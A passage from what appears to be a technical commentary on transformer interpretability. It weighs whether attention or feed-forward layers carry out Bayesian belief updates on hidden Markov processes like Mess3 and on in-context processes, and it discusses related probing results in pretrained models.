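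No experiment in the paper removes only the feed-forward layers, and most of the plots supporting the proposed division of labour come from a different task. In that task, the network learns a one-to-one mapping between symbols. Attention spreads widely in the first layer and concentrates on the remaining possibilities in deeper layers. The hidden mapping never changes, so the task has no counterpart to the transition step.

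In Mess3 the transition matrix T is fixed, so a linear map can apply it to the belief. For a fresh process, both the belief and the matrix vary, so even the transition step requires multiplying two varying quantities. With five states, an update then needs 25 products for the transition and five more for the likelihoods.

Attention is well suited to the first 25. Ten header tokens would be enough to hold two five-by-five matrices, with one row per token. If a head weights the row of T for state i by the belief in state i, its output is the weighted sum of the rows, which is ηT. Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so they can represent a belief. The head could also include the new token's evidence. If each score is the logarithm of a state's predicted probability plus the logarithm of its likelihood, the softmax multiplies the probability by the likelihood and divides by the total,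 so the MLP would only have to supply the logarithms.

Nobody has shown that the trained network works this way, and Agarwal and colleagues' probe measurements suggest that the MLPs carry out the updates. Still, the possibility limits what we can conclude about Mess3 from their test. Attention weights that depend on content would help a network that has to find the matrices in its context much more than they would help a Mess3 network.

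One update per layer is too slow for the nine-layer network. Doubling would cover 20 observations in five layers and 50 in six, but it needs whole matrix products, each taking 125 multiplications for five states, and it has to look back a fixed number of positions. The network learned embeddings for absolute positions, and training on 20 observations would not have adjusted the embeddings for later positions. A scheme based on fixed distances should therefore fail abruptly beyond 20 observations, but the error grew smoothly up to 50.

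The failure of the variant without attention in its top two layers is also hard to explain by reach alone. Seven layers that each double the reach could cover 128 tokens, yet this network failed badly at 50. Its entropy error there was more than four times that of the networks with no attention, so it was not merely predicting from overall token frequencies.

Pretrained language models face a harder problem because they aren't given the matrices. Dai and colleagues tested 12 open models on 75 processes and found that no single algorithm matched the models' predictions in every case. In the models whose activations they examined, different stages of the computation appeared in different layers, and the representations changed with the process. They analyzed the models layer by layer, so their results can indicate the depth at which a model forms its prediction, but not whether attention or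 the MLP at that depth is responsible.
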